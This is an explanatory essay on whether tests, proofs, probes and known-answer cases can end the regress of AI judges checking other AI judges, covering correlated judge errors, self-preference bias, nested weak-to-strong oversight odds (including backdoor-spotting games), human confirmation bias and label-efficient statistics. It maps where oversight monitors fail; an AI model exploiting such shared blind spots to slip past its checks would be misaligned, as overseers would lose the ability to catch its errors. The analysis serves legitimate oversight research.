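# Can non-evaluative signals end the regress in AI oversight chains?

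## What is the regress, and what would end it?

AI oversight means checking what AI systems produce and do, so that people can catch errors and misconduct in time to prevent harm. Other AI systems now do a growing share of this checking. Engineers therefore face a problem that philosophers have known since antiquity. If a verdict deserves trust only when something else supports it, whatever supports it needs support as well.

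Suppose a software company's coding model writes a patch meant to stop the payment page from charging customers twice when a connection drops. An AI judge compares the patch with the bug report and approves it. The company knows that models sometimes approve bad code, so it has a second AI judge audit the first. The second judge reads the patch, the bug report and the first judge's reasons, and agrees, so the patch goes live.

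A judge is a model or person that assesses a piece of work and gives a verdict on it. An oversight chain is a series of judges in which each checks the work or the verdicts of the one before. Suppose a company has a model review code, but doubts whether a model's approval is good evidence that the code is correct, so it adds a second model as a judge. The second judge may catch a mistake the first one made, but its verdict is also just a model's approval, so the same doubt applies to it, and would apply to a third judge or a tenth. The regress is that each judge in the chain needs a further judge to vouch for it.

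Researchers call a model in the second judge's position a meta-judge. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys the method, which researchers developed because ordinary AI judges react to the wording of the prompt and have systematic biases. Much the same problems apply to meta-judges, since the survey lists sensitivity to the prompt and biases that models share among the method's open problems.

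*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) makes the regress more precise by describing a judge in terms of the cases it cannot tell apart. A judge whose rubric covers only the final answer of a worked solution must give the same mark to a sound derivation and one that reaches the right answer by luck, however carefully it applies the rubric. Certifying that a judge draws enough distinctions for its task would take a judge that draws finer ones, which would then need certifying too. The series need not be infinite, because a finite set of cases allows only a finite number of successively finer judges. In Mahran's words, "what fails is not length but grounding", because every step relies on a judge whose adequacy nobody has established. The theory assumes that a judge's perception is exact, whereas real models are noisy, but the regress hardly depends on that assumption.

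### Chains of AI judges in 2026

Chains like the one in the example exist. One practitioner post, listed as a source in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), describes a coding set-up in which Claude writes, Codex reviews and a third tool, Bugbot, triages. Single AI judges are far more common, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) points to hundreds of documented production systems that use them. In medicine, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes models that grade AI-written clinical text against rubrics from clinicians. Teams then use the grades to choose a prompt or to train the next model. AI judges are also used in the loops by which AI systems improve themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, treats every such loop as a bet that some signal can replace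 human judgement, and reports that researchers have begun to evaluate the judges too.

Putting a person at the end of the chain does not escape the regress, because it applies to human judges as much as to models. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists applied the same guidelines to the same transcripts but reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's warnings were meaningful. A person may still notice what models miss, and others can hold a person to account, but the volume of work makes this arrangement hard to sustain.

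Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one vendor's documentation system drafts notes for more than a million patient encounters a week. The best measurements of how human checking changes come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. During that time, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their output of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that have passed review). By the end, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The load on each reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, which is equally consistent with AI review working and with faults taking longer to surface than the study lasted.

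The drift extends beyond that firm. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI research code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Reviewers' comments per line of code fell for every type of pull request. Some firms forbid human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instructions to its coding agents, "Code must not be reviewed by humans." *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, draws on interviews with 25 experts and finds that current oversight methods largely work but rest on foundations that are likely to erode.

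### Signals that are not judgements

Some checks need no judge. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of dose arithmetic, where a preset rule determines whether the sum is right. By contrast, somebody has to read and interpret the evidence to decide whether a clinical note captured what mattered in a visit. A non-evaluative signal is a result like the dose check's, produced by a fixed procedure or a measurement with no fresh judgement of the case. It becomes an anchor when the designers of an oversight chain intend the chain to stop there. For the payment patch, they could choose among four kinds of anchor.

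- Tests and measured outcomes: the company runs the patched code on a connection that drops halfway, or counts double charges in the month after release.
- Proofs: a small program checks, step by step, a mathematical argument that the code meets its specification, the statement of what the code should do.
- Probes: a small classifier reads a property off the coding model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The property might be whether the model represents its own patch as faulty.
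- Known-answer cases: the company slips in patches whose correct verdict it already knows, and scores the judges on them.

Tests, proofs and probes provide evidence about the patch or the model that wrote it, while known-answer cases do so for the judge, which then assesses ordinary patches on its own.

The boundary between a signal and a judgement is not sharp. An engineer wrote the payment test and decided what would count as a pass, and researchers train a probe on examples that somebody has labelled. *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI* (Sarkar, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about British financial regulation. It sorts the agent's trust signals into programmatic checks, comparisons with labels, and scores from an AI judge. One signal is whether an answer rests on the rule it cites. Counting the words that the two texts share is a fixed procedure, but if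 a model reads both texts instead, an option Sarkar mentions for richer set-ups, the signal becomes a judge score. Comparing the agent's decision to answer or defer with a label is also mechanical, but Sarkar generated the labels from templates, without a compliance expert.

So an anchor does contain judgement, but that judgement is made in advance. The engineer decided what the payment test would accept before the patch existed, and the decision applies to every patch alike and can be read by anyone. An AI judge forms its view while reading the patch, so anything in the patch can sway the verdict, even a reassuring comment in the code.

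An anchor's value depends partly on its reliability, which is how consistently it gives the same reading for the same state of affairs, and partly on its validity, which is whether it measures what people take it to measure. An anchor can easily be reliable without being valid. Norman and colleagues gave AI judges pairs of answers in both orders, so a judge indifferent to position would pick the first answer half the time. Two of the judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their verdicts almost perfectly from run to run (test–retest reliability of at least 0.95) but deviated from the even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, respectively. A judge that always chose the first answer, or a payment test that passed every patch, would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

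Coverage is the share of the cases that matter on which an anchor can give a reading. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a note that omits the advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. A dose checker can't detect that omission, however accurate it is about doses. Similarly, the payment test covers dropped connections but not customers who click twice.

### Where a chain of reasons can go

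Ancient writers credit the classical form of the problem to Agrippa, a sceptic who probably lived towards the end of the first century CE. If you keep asking someone for the reason behind each reason they give, the answers may stop at something the person accepts without a reason, return to an earlier claim, or go on for ever. Philosophers now call these three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma. Agrippa took them as grounds for suspending judgement, but a company that has to ship a patch cannot do that for long. Each outcome has a counterpart in oversight.

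An oversight chain ends when its designers accept a check without requiring a further verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose proposed changes go through both an AI judge and a set of mechanical gates. A mechanical rejection overrides the judge's approval, but a change that passes every gate still depends on the judge for whatever the gates don't cover. The chain therefore rests entirely on the gates when they reject a change, and only partly on them when it approves one. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) starts from a monitor that needs a second monitor and then a third, and concludes that only a direct interrupt, triggered without reasoning as pain is, can end the series. Such an interrupt has no reasoning to doubt, but its validity still depends on whether it fires on the right occasions.

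An oversight chain is circular when a judge's credibility depends on the thing it judges. *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures* (2026) argues that this happens whenever one language model judges another, because the output and the verdict are claims of the same type. This seems too strong, since two models can usefully check each other's work if they make different mistakes, just as two people can. A clearer case of circularity is a training method in Silva and colleagues' survey, in which a single model takes turns as author, judge and meta-judge, then learns from the resulting preferences.

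Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues formally that a chain of AI supervisors never ends in an unconditional certificate of safety. In practice, a chain has a budget, and when the money runs out, somebody accepts the last judge's verdict. The chain then stops at an assumption, usually one that nobody chose or examined. Much of the case for anchors is that they make the stopping point a deliberate choice, though one can still ask what supports the anchor.

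### Four meanings of "ending the regress"

The claim that a test or a proof ends the regress could mean any of four things, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. Nobody consults a further judge. The patch goes live if it passes the payment test, and the matter is closed. Any fixed rule achieves this much, including a useless one: a company that accepted every patch whose file name began with a vowel would have no regress in this sense.

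2. The remaining error has a known bound. The company can state, say, that at most 2 in 100 approved patches are faulty, at a given level of confidence. For that it needs the ground truth, meaning the correct answers themselves, on at least a sample of patches. The figure also goes out of date. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that when a vendor updates the underlying model, the result is a new version of the judge even if the product keeps its name.

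3. Somebody certifies outright that the system is safe. This would mean that the coding model never produces a harmful patch, whatever anyone asks of it. Gumbau Mezquita holds that no algorithm can guarantee such a property for a general system that keeps modifying itself. A proof that one patch meets its specification is a much smaller claim.

4. The remaining trust moves to something easier to inspect. The company no longer has to trust a model's reading of a thousand-line patch; it has to trust a forty-line test, which an engineer can read in an afternoon and which stays the same from one patch to the next. This can be a real gain even when nobody can put a bound on the error. It does require that the engineer actually reads the test, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, people were approving more and more code without a comment.

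## Can AI judges check one another without an anchor?

The cheapest alternative to an anchor is another judge. A company that already pays for one AI judge can add a second for little more money, without first having to write a test, construct a proof or label any data. The second judge's usefulness depends mostly on how often it errs on the same cases as the first.

### The case for mutual checking

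Suppose the company's coding model writes 200 bad patches in a year, and a patch goes live only if every judge approves it. The first judge misses 20% of the bad patches, or 40. If a second judge has the same miss rate and its mistakes are independent of the first judge's, it misses 8 of those 40. A third judge of the same kind would leave one or two. Together the three judges miss less than 1% of the bad patches, even though nobody has certified any of them. If real judges behave like this, the regress does little harm in practice, because the company can use a few mediocre judges that miss different patches instead of finding one it can trust completely. However, each extra judge also wrongly rejects some good patches.

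Condorcet proved a similar result about voting in 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, the majority's accuracy rises toward certainty as voters are added. Some panels of AI judges do outperform all their members, including the panel of 21 judge configurations in *SynthAVE* (2026), which tests a method for labelling products in online shops.

A weak judge can improve a stronger model. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained larger language models on labels from smaller models across 15 language tasks. The larger models initially averaged 75.1% accuracy, 4.1 points below their small supervisors, which had already been trained on the tasks. Training on the labels raised the larger models' accuracy by 7.4 points, putting them ahead of their supervisors. They gained most on tasks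 where the two models' mistakes overlapped least. This counts against the view that one language model's verdict on another is always circular, since the supervisor evidently contributed knowledge that the larger model lacked.

### How much models' mistakes overlap

The optimistic calculation depends on the two judges' errors being independent. Suppose the second judge still misses 40 of the 200 bad patches, but 32 of them are among the 40 that the first judge missed. Then 32 bad patches go live instead of 8. The company wouldn't see the problem in the second judge's own record, because its miss rate is still 20% and it catches 152 of the 160 bad patches that the first judge caught.

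A blind spot that all the judges share is worse, because adding judges doesn't remove it. Suppose 30 of the bad patches rely on the payment provider discarding duplicate charges, and every model wrongly believes that it does. Every judge will miss those 30. Even if the judges' other mistakes are independent, a second judge only reduces the number of bad patches that go live from 40 to about 31, and adding more judges can't reduce it below 30.

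Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far real judges are from independence. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority label as the correct answer. The measure of independence comes from survey statistics:

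effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. Kohli found an r of 0.39, so the nine judges count as 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same r could never raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The loss shows up in accuracy. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94% by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, and its best member reached 71.8% alone. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such pair. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence. In the main analysis, Kohli attributes only 6.8% of the shortfall to some pairs being hard for every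 judge.

Using judges from different developers did little to make their errors more independent. In each of the three pairs of models with the most similar errors, the two models came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Human errors are also correlated, but less so. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators judging the same items would be equivalent to between four and six independent votes.

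Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a "mistake" on them may only be a minority opinion. But the nine judges were worth just 2.0 votes on a second benchmark, RewardBench, whose items have fixed correct answers. Results for other panels are similar. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open-weight judges at 3.5 independent ones, with an average error correlation of 0.21. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 votes. *RoPoLL* (2026) found correlations between 0.49 and 0.71 for 13 judges on three datasets, and the benefit of adding judges levelled off at about three.

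Kohli warns that judges' errors may overlap to a different degree in code review. As a rough guide, two judges that each miss 20% of bad patches would let about 15 of the 200 through at the correlation in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and about 21 at Kohli's. The second judge is worth having at either correlation, but it helps much less than it would if the judges' errors were independent, and a third or fourth judge adds even less.

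The panel in *SynthAVE* did better than its best member, while Kohli's on the whole did not. These results seem to conflict, but the difference matters less to a company without an answer key because, as Kohli points out, identifying the best judge requires known answers. Such a company may reasonably use a panel to avoid relying on one badly chosen judge, even if the panel is worth only two or three votes.

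### Judges favour models like themselves

A judge can also share errors with the model it is judging, which threatens oversight more directly. Goel and colleagues built a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. It subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracies from the models' actual rate of agreement, then scales the result so that 1 means perfect agreement. Nine judges then marked 39 models' free-text answers to exam questions without seeing the solutions. The study measured each model's actual accuracy separately, using multiple-choice tests.

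Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama scored 51%. Part of the correlation arises because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Stopping a model from marking its own work is therefore not enough, because a different model that shares its misconceptions will tend to accept the same errors.

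Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models from a public leaderboard and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this continues, individual judges will become more accurate, but combining them will help less. The data stop in early 2025 and cover only multiple-choice questions, so the trend may not hold for current systems or longer tasks. Kohli's newer data weakly suggest the same pattern. A panel of the best judge from each developer was equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, fewer than the full panel of nine, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

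### Chains that climb from weak to strong

The judges so far have all examined the same piece of work. Under nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that goes well, the stronger model is trusted to oversee one that is stronger still, and so on up to a system that the first overseer could not have supervised directly. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled each level as a game between an overseer and a more capable opponent. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which is used in chess to convert differences in skill into odds of winning, and estimated how skill at four such games rises with general ability.

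They used these estimates to calculate the chance of successfully overseeing a system 400 points above the first overseer. The chance was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding hidden traitors), 10.0% for spotting a backdoor in code and 9.4% for a game called Wargames. It was lower for stronger systems. These are projections from games between existing models, and nobody has run such a chain on a system that was really trying to escape control. Still, a one-in-ten chance of catching a backdoor is far too low for a chain that has no other safeguard.

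Adding levels leaves each overseer a smaller gap to cover, which improves its chance of success, but the chain succeeds only if every level does, so the probabilities multiply. In a simplified version of the model, suppose each overseer has a head start of 400 points because finding a fault is easier than hiding one. A single level covering a 400-point gap then succeeds half the time. If the gap is split into two levels of 200 points, each succeeds 76% of the time and the chain succeeds 58% of the time. With four levels the chain's success rate falls to 52%, and with ten it falls to 31%. Without the head start, one level succeeds only 9% of the time, and a chain of two succeeds 6% of the time. Each task therefore has a best number of levels, which Engels and colleagues derive for their own model, and adding more weakens the chain.

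### The person at the end

Many designs put a person after the last AI judge. If people made different mistakes from models, that person could catch errors the judges missed. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how well non-specialists check an AI's answers when they know what the AI has said.

In the study, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they first gave their own estimate. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI help. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

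GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The participants were right on 74% without the research list and 73% with it, so someone who had accepted every answer would have done at least as well. After their research, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it, and one wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

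Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. Their design can't fully separate bias from reasonable inference, because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before starting their research. A person who knows that the AI is usually right, and finds no objection after 20 minutes, has some reason to lean towards its answer. The research did have some value, since people moved less towards GPT-4's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. Either way, the practical effect on an oversight chain is much the same, because a person who starts from the AI's verdict tends to adopt its errors.

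The study used a 2023 model and non-experts, and it didn't test more elaborate methods such as multi-round debates. An experienced engineer reading a patch may do far better than a freelancer reading about surgery. But earlier evidence that people and models do well together also now looks weaker. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people who consulted a language model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On its factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. That fits with people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy produces good scores, but it doesn't protect people from the model's errors on questions they can't answer themselves.

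### What disagreement can prove

Without an answer key, a company can't tell how much to trust its judges' agreement, but it can sometimes learn from their disagreement. If one judge calls a patch safe and another calls it unsafe, the company knows that at least one is wrong, even if it doesn't know whether the patch is safe. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends this observation into a method for ruling out claims about how accurate a group of judges is.

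Suppose a judge labels each of ten patches bad or good. A full score sheet for the judge contains three numbers: how many patches are actually bad, how many of those the judge labelled bad, and how many of the good ones it labelled good. Before anyone looks at the judge's answers, 286 such score sheets are possible.

Now suppose the judge said "bad" 4 times and "good" 6 times. It can't have been right about more than 4 bad patches or more than 6 good ones, and dropping the sheets that break these limits leaves 210. (One passage of the paper prints 285 and 235, but direct counting gives 286 and 210.)

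Some of the remaining sheets are still inconsistent. For example, on one sheet 7 patches are bad, the judge caught 3 of them, and it correctly passed 1 good patch. If only 1 of its 6 "good" verdicts was right, the other 5 were given to bad patches, which leaves 2 bad patches for it to have caught, not 3. Corrada-Emmanuel rules out such cases with equations that require the counts to add up, leaving 35 sheets. Anywhere from 0 to 4 of the "bad" verdicts may be right, which gives 5 options, and anywhere from 0 to 6 of the "good" verdicts, which gives 7. Each combination determines the whole sheet, so there are 5 times 7, or 35, possible sheets.

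A single judge's verdicts don't show how accurate it is, since the 35 sheets include one on which it is always right and one on which it is always wrong. Adding a second judge narrows the possibilities, because both must be scored against the same answer key. Suppose the second judge called 7 of the ten patches bad and 3 good. If 6 patches are bad, the first judge caught at most 4 of them, or 67%. If only 5 are bad, the second judge passed at most 3 of the 5 good ones, or 60%. Checking every possible number of bad patches this way shows that at least one judge must be no more than 67% accurate on either the bad patches or the good ones. A company that requires 70% on both therefore knows that at least one of its judges falls short, but not which one. Corrada-Emmanuel calls this a no-knowledge alarm.

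The alarm has worked on real models. In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) had language models grade 281 answers to arithmetic problems. They required each grader to grade more than half of the wrong answers correctly, and more than half of the right ones. Mistral Large called 27 answers wrong, while GPT-4 Turbo called 234 wrong and 47 right. If 54 or more answers were really wrong, Mistral Large caught at most half of them. If fewer were wrong, at least 228 were right, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted at most 47 of those. So at least one of the two models failed the requirement, however many answers were really wrong. By the answer key, which the alarm never used, both failed. Mistral Large caught 26 of 237 wrong answers, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted 21 of 44 right ones.

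A later example doesn't hold up. Corrada-Emmanuel applied the method to 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which graders read answers from two chatbots, A and B, and pick the better one or declare a tie. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was the pooled vote of the benchmark's authors. The authors chose A 5 times and B 10 times and declared 10 ties, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times and B 18 times and declared 3 ties. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses the same data but swaps the two graders' labels. The item-by-item list in the other paper that uses these data shows that the authors declared the 10 ties.

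These totals can justify the alarm only if the accuracy requirement is stricter than two-thirds, although *Logical Consistency* says they set it off for any requirement above 46%. Suppose that A was really better in 6 comparisons and B in 15, and that 4 were ties. The authors could then have been right on 5 of the 6, 10 of the 15 and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 on 4 of the 6, all 15 and 3 of the 4. Both graders would be at least two-thirds accurate on every label. Measured against a vote of human experts, both graders did badly. The authors matched the experts on 1 of the 4 comparisons where the experts preferred A, and GPT-4 matched them on 1 of the 7 they called ties. An alarm would therefore have been correct, but the totals alone don't prove that the graders did badly, and such proof is the method's main benefit.

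Agreement can never set off the alarm. If two judges give the same verdict on every patch, they could both be right every time or both be wrong every time, and there is no way to tell which from their answers alone. Agreement can still be evidence that a verdict is right. In Kohli's data, the panel was right on 91% of the pairs where it was unanimous and on 63% of the rest, but Kohli needed the human labels to measure this. The alarm therefore does not flag the 30 patches in the shared blind spot, where every judge gives the same wrong verdict, and these are the patches the company most needs to know about.

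Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues nevertheless write that completeness in such a logic "terminates evaluation chains". By completeness they mean that their equations cover every pattern of agreement and disagreement that a group of judges can produce. The claim is only partly right, because the alarm can end a chain in a rejection but not in an approval. When the alarm sounds, the company has a proof that at least one judge falls short, and no further judge could overturn it. The calculation is a non-evaluative signal, and the chain can stop there, provided that the cases have correct answers. When the alarm stays silent, the company knows only that nothing has ruled its judges out, and it still has to decide whether to trust them. The two 2025 papers make weaker claims, and *No-Knowledge Alarms* speaks only of ways to "ameliorate" the problem.

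The 2024 paper contains the best argument against the stronger reading. It shows that if three judges err independently, the pattern of their votes almost determines how accurate each judge is, without an answer key. Two solutions remain. For example, either 80% of the patches are bad and a certain judge is right 90% of the time, or 20% are bad and that judge is right 10% of the time. Both solutions predict the same votes, so choosing between them requires an outside fact, such as whether more than half of the patches are bad. The paper concludes that "supervision is always necessary", even for yes-or-no questions. A single known answer can be enough, though. If the equations show that one judge is either always right or always wrong, knowing whether one patch is bad settles which, and that also determines how accurate the other two judges are.

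## How many known answers does a chain of judges need?

Cases with known answers let a company measure how far to trust a judge, which it cannot do by having judges check each other. Suppose engineers randomly sample patches that the AI judges approved and examine each one closely enough to establish whether it is faulty. If they find no faults in 149 patches, the company can say with 95% confidence that at most 2% of approved patches are faulty. To claim at most 0.1% with the same confidence, it needs about 3,000 patches with no faults.

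These numbers don't depend on how many patches the company ships or how many judges it uses. Engineers can treat a chain of ten judges as one judge, because only the correctness of the last verdict matters. But 3,000 careful examinations are expensive, and the company must repeat them whenever the coding model or a judge changes. AI verdicts cost almost nothing, so statisticians have looked for ways to learn more from a few known answers by combining them with many AI verdicts.

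### Correcting for a judge's errors

Suppose the company wants to know what share of its coding model's patches are good. An AI judge approves 70% of 10,000 patches, but it passes some bad patches and rejects some good ones. Known-answer cases show that it passes 95% of good patches (its true-pass rate) and 30% of bad ones (its false-pass rate). The correction is:

true rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) / (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

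This gives (70 − 30) / (95 − 30), or about 62%. As a check, if 6,154 of 10,000 patches are good, the judge passes 5,846 of them and 1,154 of the 3,846 bad ones. That makes 7,000 in all, or 70%.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to AI judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and show that raw pass rates are too high for weak models and too low for strong ones. With the judge above, a coding model that improved from 50% good patches to 90% would seem to improve only from 62.5% to 88.5%.

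The denominator is the gap between the two pass rates, which measures how well the judge tells good patches from bad. With a gap of 65 points, a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes an error of about 1.5 points in the answer. If the judge passed 90% of bad patches, the gap would be 5 points and the same error would become 20 points.

A second method, prediction-powered inference, skips the error rates and estimates the judge's average bias directly:

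estimate = judge's average on all cases + average of (label − judge's verdict) on the labelled cases

Labels and verdicts count as 1 for good and 0 for bad. Suppose engineers label 400 random patches and find that 63% are good, while the judge approved 72% of the same patches. The judge is 9 points too generous, so the company subtracts 9 points from the judge's overall approval rate of 70% and gets 61%. The labels alone would have given 63%, but the judge's higher approval rate on the sample suggests that these patches were slightly better than average.

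The variance of the estimate has two parts. The first comes from the judged cases and shrinks towards zero as the judge reads more patches. The second is the variance of (label − verdict), divided by the number of labelled cases. That difference is zero whenever the judge is right, so the second part depends mostly on how often the judge is wrong. If the judge is wrong too often, the method can do worse than using the labels alone. A refined version therefore weights the judge's verdicts to minimize the variance.

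*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives variance formulas for these methods. For the judge above, with unlimited verdicts and randomly chosen labels, the formulas imply the following requirements for estimating the share of good patches to within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence.

| Method | Known answers needed |
|---|---|
| Labels alone, ignoring the judge | 364 |
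| Error-rate correction | 400 |
| Prediction-powered estimate | 214 |
| Prediction-powered estimate with the best weight | 191 |

The error-rate correction needs more labels than an estimate that ignores the judge. It uses the labelled patches only to estimate the judge's error rates, not to estimate the share of good patches directly. Chen and colleagues prove that the prediction-powered estimate always varies less than the error-rate correction in large samples.

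Lee and colleagues give a lower figure of about 200 known answers for an interval less than 10 points wide, but their example is unusually favourable because the corrected rate is zero, so the interval can extend only upwards. On real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, the error-rate correction was no more precise than human labels alone for any of the seven judges they tested. It was more precise for GPT-4.1-mini on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

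### Using the same answers twice

One advantage of the error-rate correction is that the company may be able to reuse it. If next month's patches are worse but the judge still passes 95% of good ones and 30% of bad ones, the old error rates will give the right answer. The prediction-powered estimate would be biased, because the judge's average error depends on the mix of good and bad patches. In simulations, Lee and colleagues varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set from 25% to 75% while keeping the true share in the test set at 50%. Of the methods they compared, only the error-rate correction remained unbiased.

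Reuse is safe only if the judge's error rates stay the same, and a new coding model can change them. Suppose 60% of the new model's patches are good, but its bad patches are more plausible, so the judge passes 50% of them. The judge will then approve 77% of all the new model's patches, and the company, using the old error rates, will estimate that 72% are good. It will think quality has risen ten points from the old model's 62%, when it has actually fallen two points.

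*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found this kind of reversal in real data. Two judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to exam-style questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. In mathematics, the gap between the true-pass and false-pass rates of one judge, Gemma 4 31B, was 64 points on Gemma 3's answers and 67 on Qwen's. In biology, it was 18 points on Gemma 3's answers and 53 on Qwen's. Using one set of error rates to correct the results for both models could produce a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

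In one of Fiedler's simulations, sharing the judge's error rates between models gave a worse comparison than making no correction. Fiedler recommends measuring these rates separately for each model before deciding whether to share them. That is sound advice, but the measurements require many of the known answers that sharing would have made unnecessary.

### Why a weaker judge can at best halve the work

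The best method in the table needs a little over half as many labels as ignoring the judge. A company can't do much better when the model being assessed is at least as capable as its judge, which is the situation that matters most for oversight. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that in this case no debiasing method can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge provides.

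The first step of the proof shows that, even with an unlimited supply of verdicts, each label is worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. The prediction-powered estimate with the best weight reaches this limit, so no other formula can beat it under the same assumptions. The second step shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is right no more often than the model is.

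An example shows where the half comes from. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patches are bad, and the judge is wrong about 100 patches. The company does best if all of the judge's mistakes are false alarms. The judge then flags all 100 bad patches and 100 good ones, and the company needs labels to tell the two groups apart. In this case ρ² is 0.44, and each label is as informative as 1.8 labels without the judge. If half of the mistakes are missed faults instead, ρ² is 0.20 and each label is as informative as about 1.25. The figure of 1.8 approaches 2 as faults become rarer, but never reaches it.

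The result rests on five main assumptions:

- Labels and verdicts are yes or no.
- The company labels a random sample of cases.
- The method is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right answer on average.
- The method uses only the labels and verdicts, and doesn't model which kinds of patch the judge gets wrong.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the model succeeds at its task.

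The last assumption is the easiest for companies to avoid, because checking work is sometimes much easier than doing it. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the ceiling for the prediction-powered estimate rises from 2 to 4. In their experiments, though, the gain stayed below 2 in almost every case, even when the judge was somewhat stronger than the model. It clearly exceeded 2 only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little.

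The limit is severe for a good coding model. If 95% of its patches are good, measuring that figure to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 labels, and a judge that is also right 95% of the time can't reduce this below about 900. The limit applies to estimating an average, but not to catching individual faults. A judge that flags every bad patch and an equal number of good ones would be very useful to a company that can review the flagged patches.

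Dorner and colleagues also show that how often a judge is right, which developers usually report, is a poor measure of its usefulness. If 90% of patches are good, a judge that approves everything is right 90% of the time but provides no information. A weak judge can even rank models backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those extra correct answers disagrees with the judge's, so the best model gets the lowest score.

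### Cheaper labels and unidentifiable bias

Some methods from 2026 drop one of Dorner and colleagues' assumptions. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the estimate be unbiased. It uses the labelled cases to work out a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then finds the failure rate that best fits all the data while keeping the error rates within those ranges. This prevents a small, unlucky sample from producing an absurd estimate of an error rate, but it introduces some bias if the true rate lies outside its range. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that sorts cases by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce.

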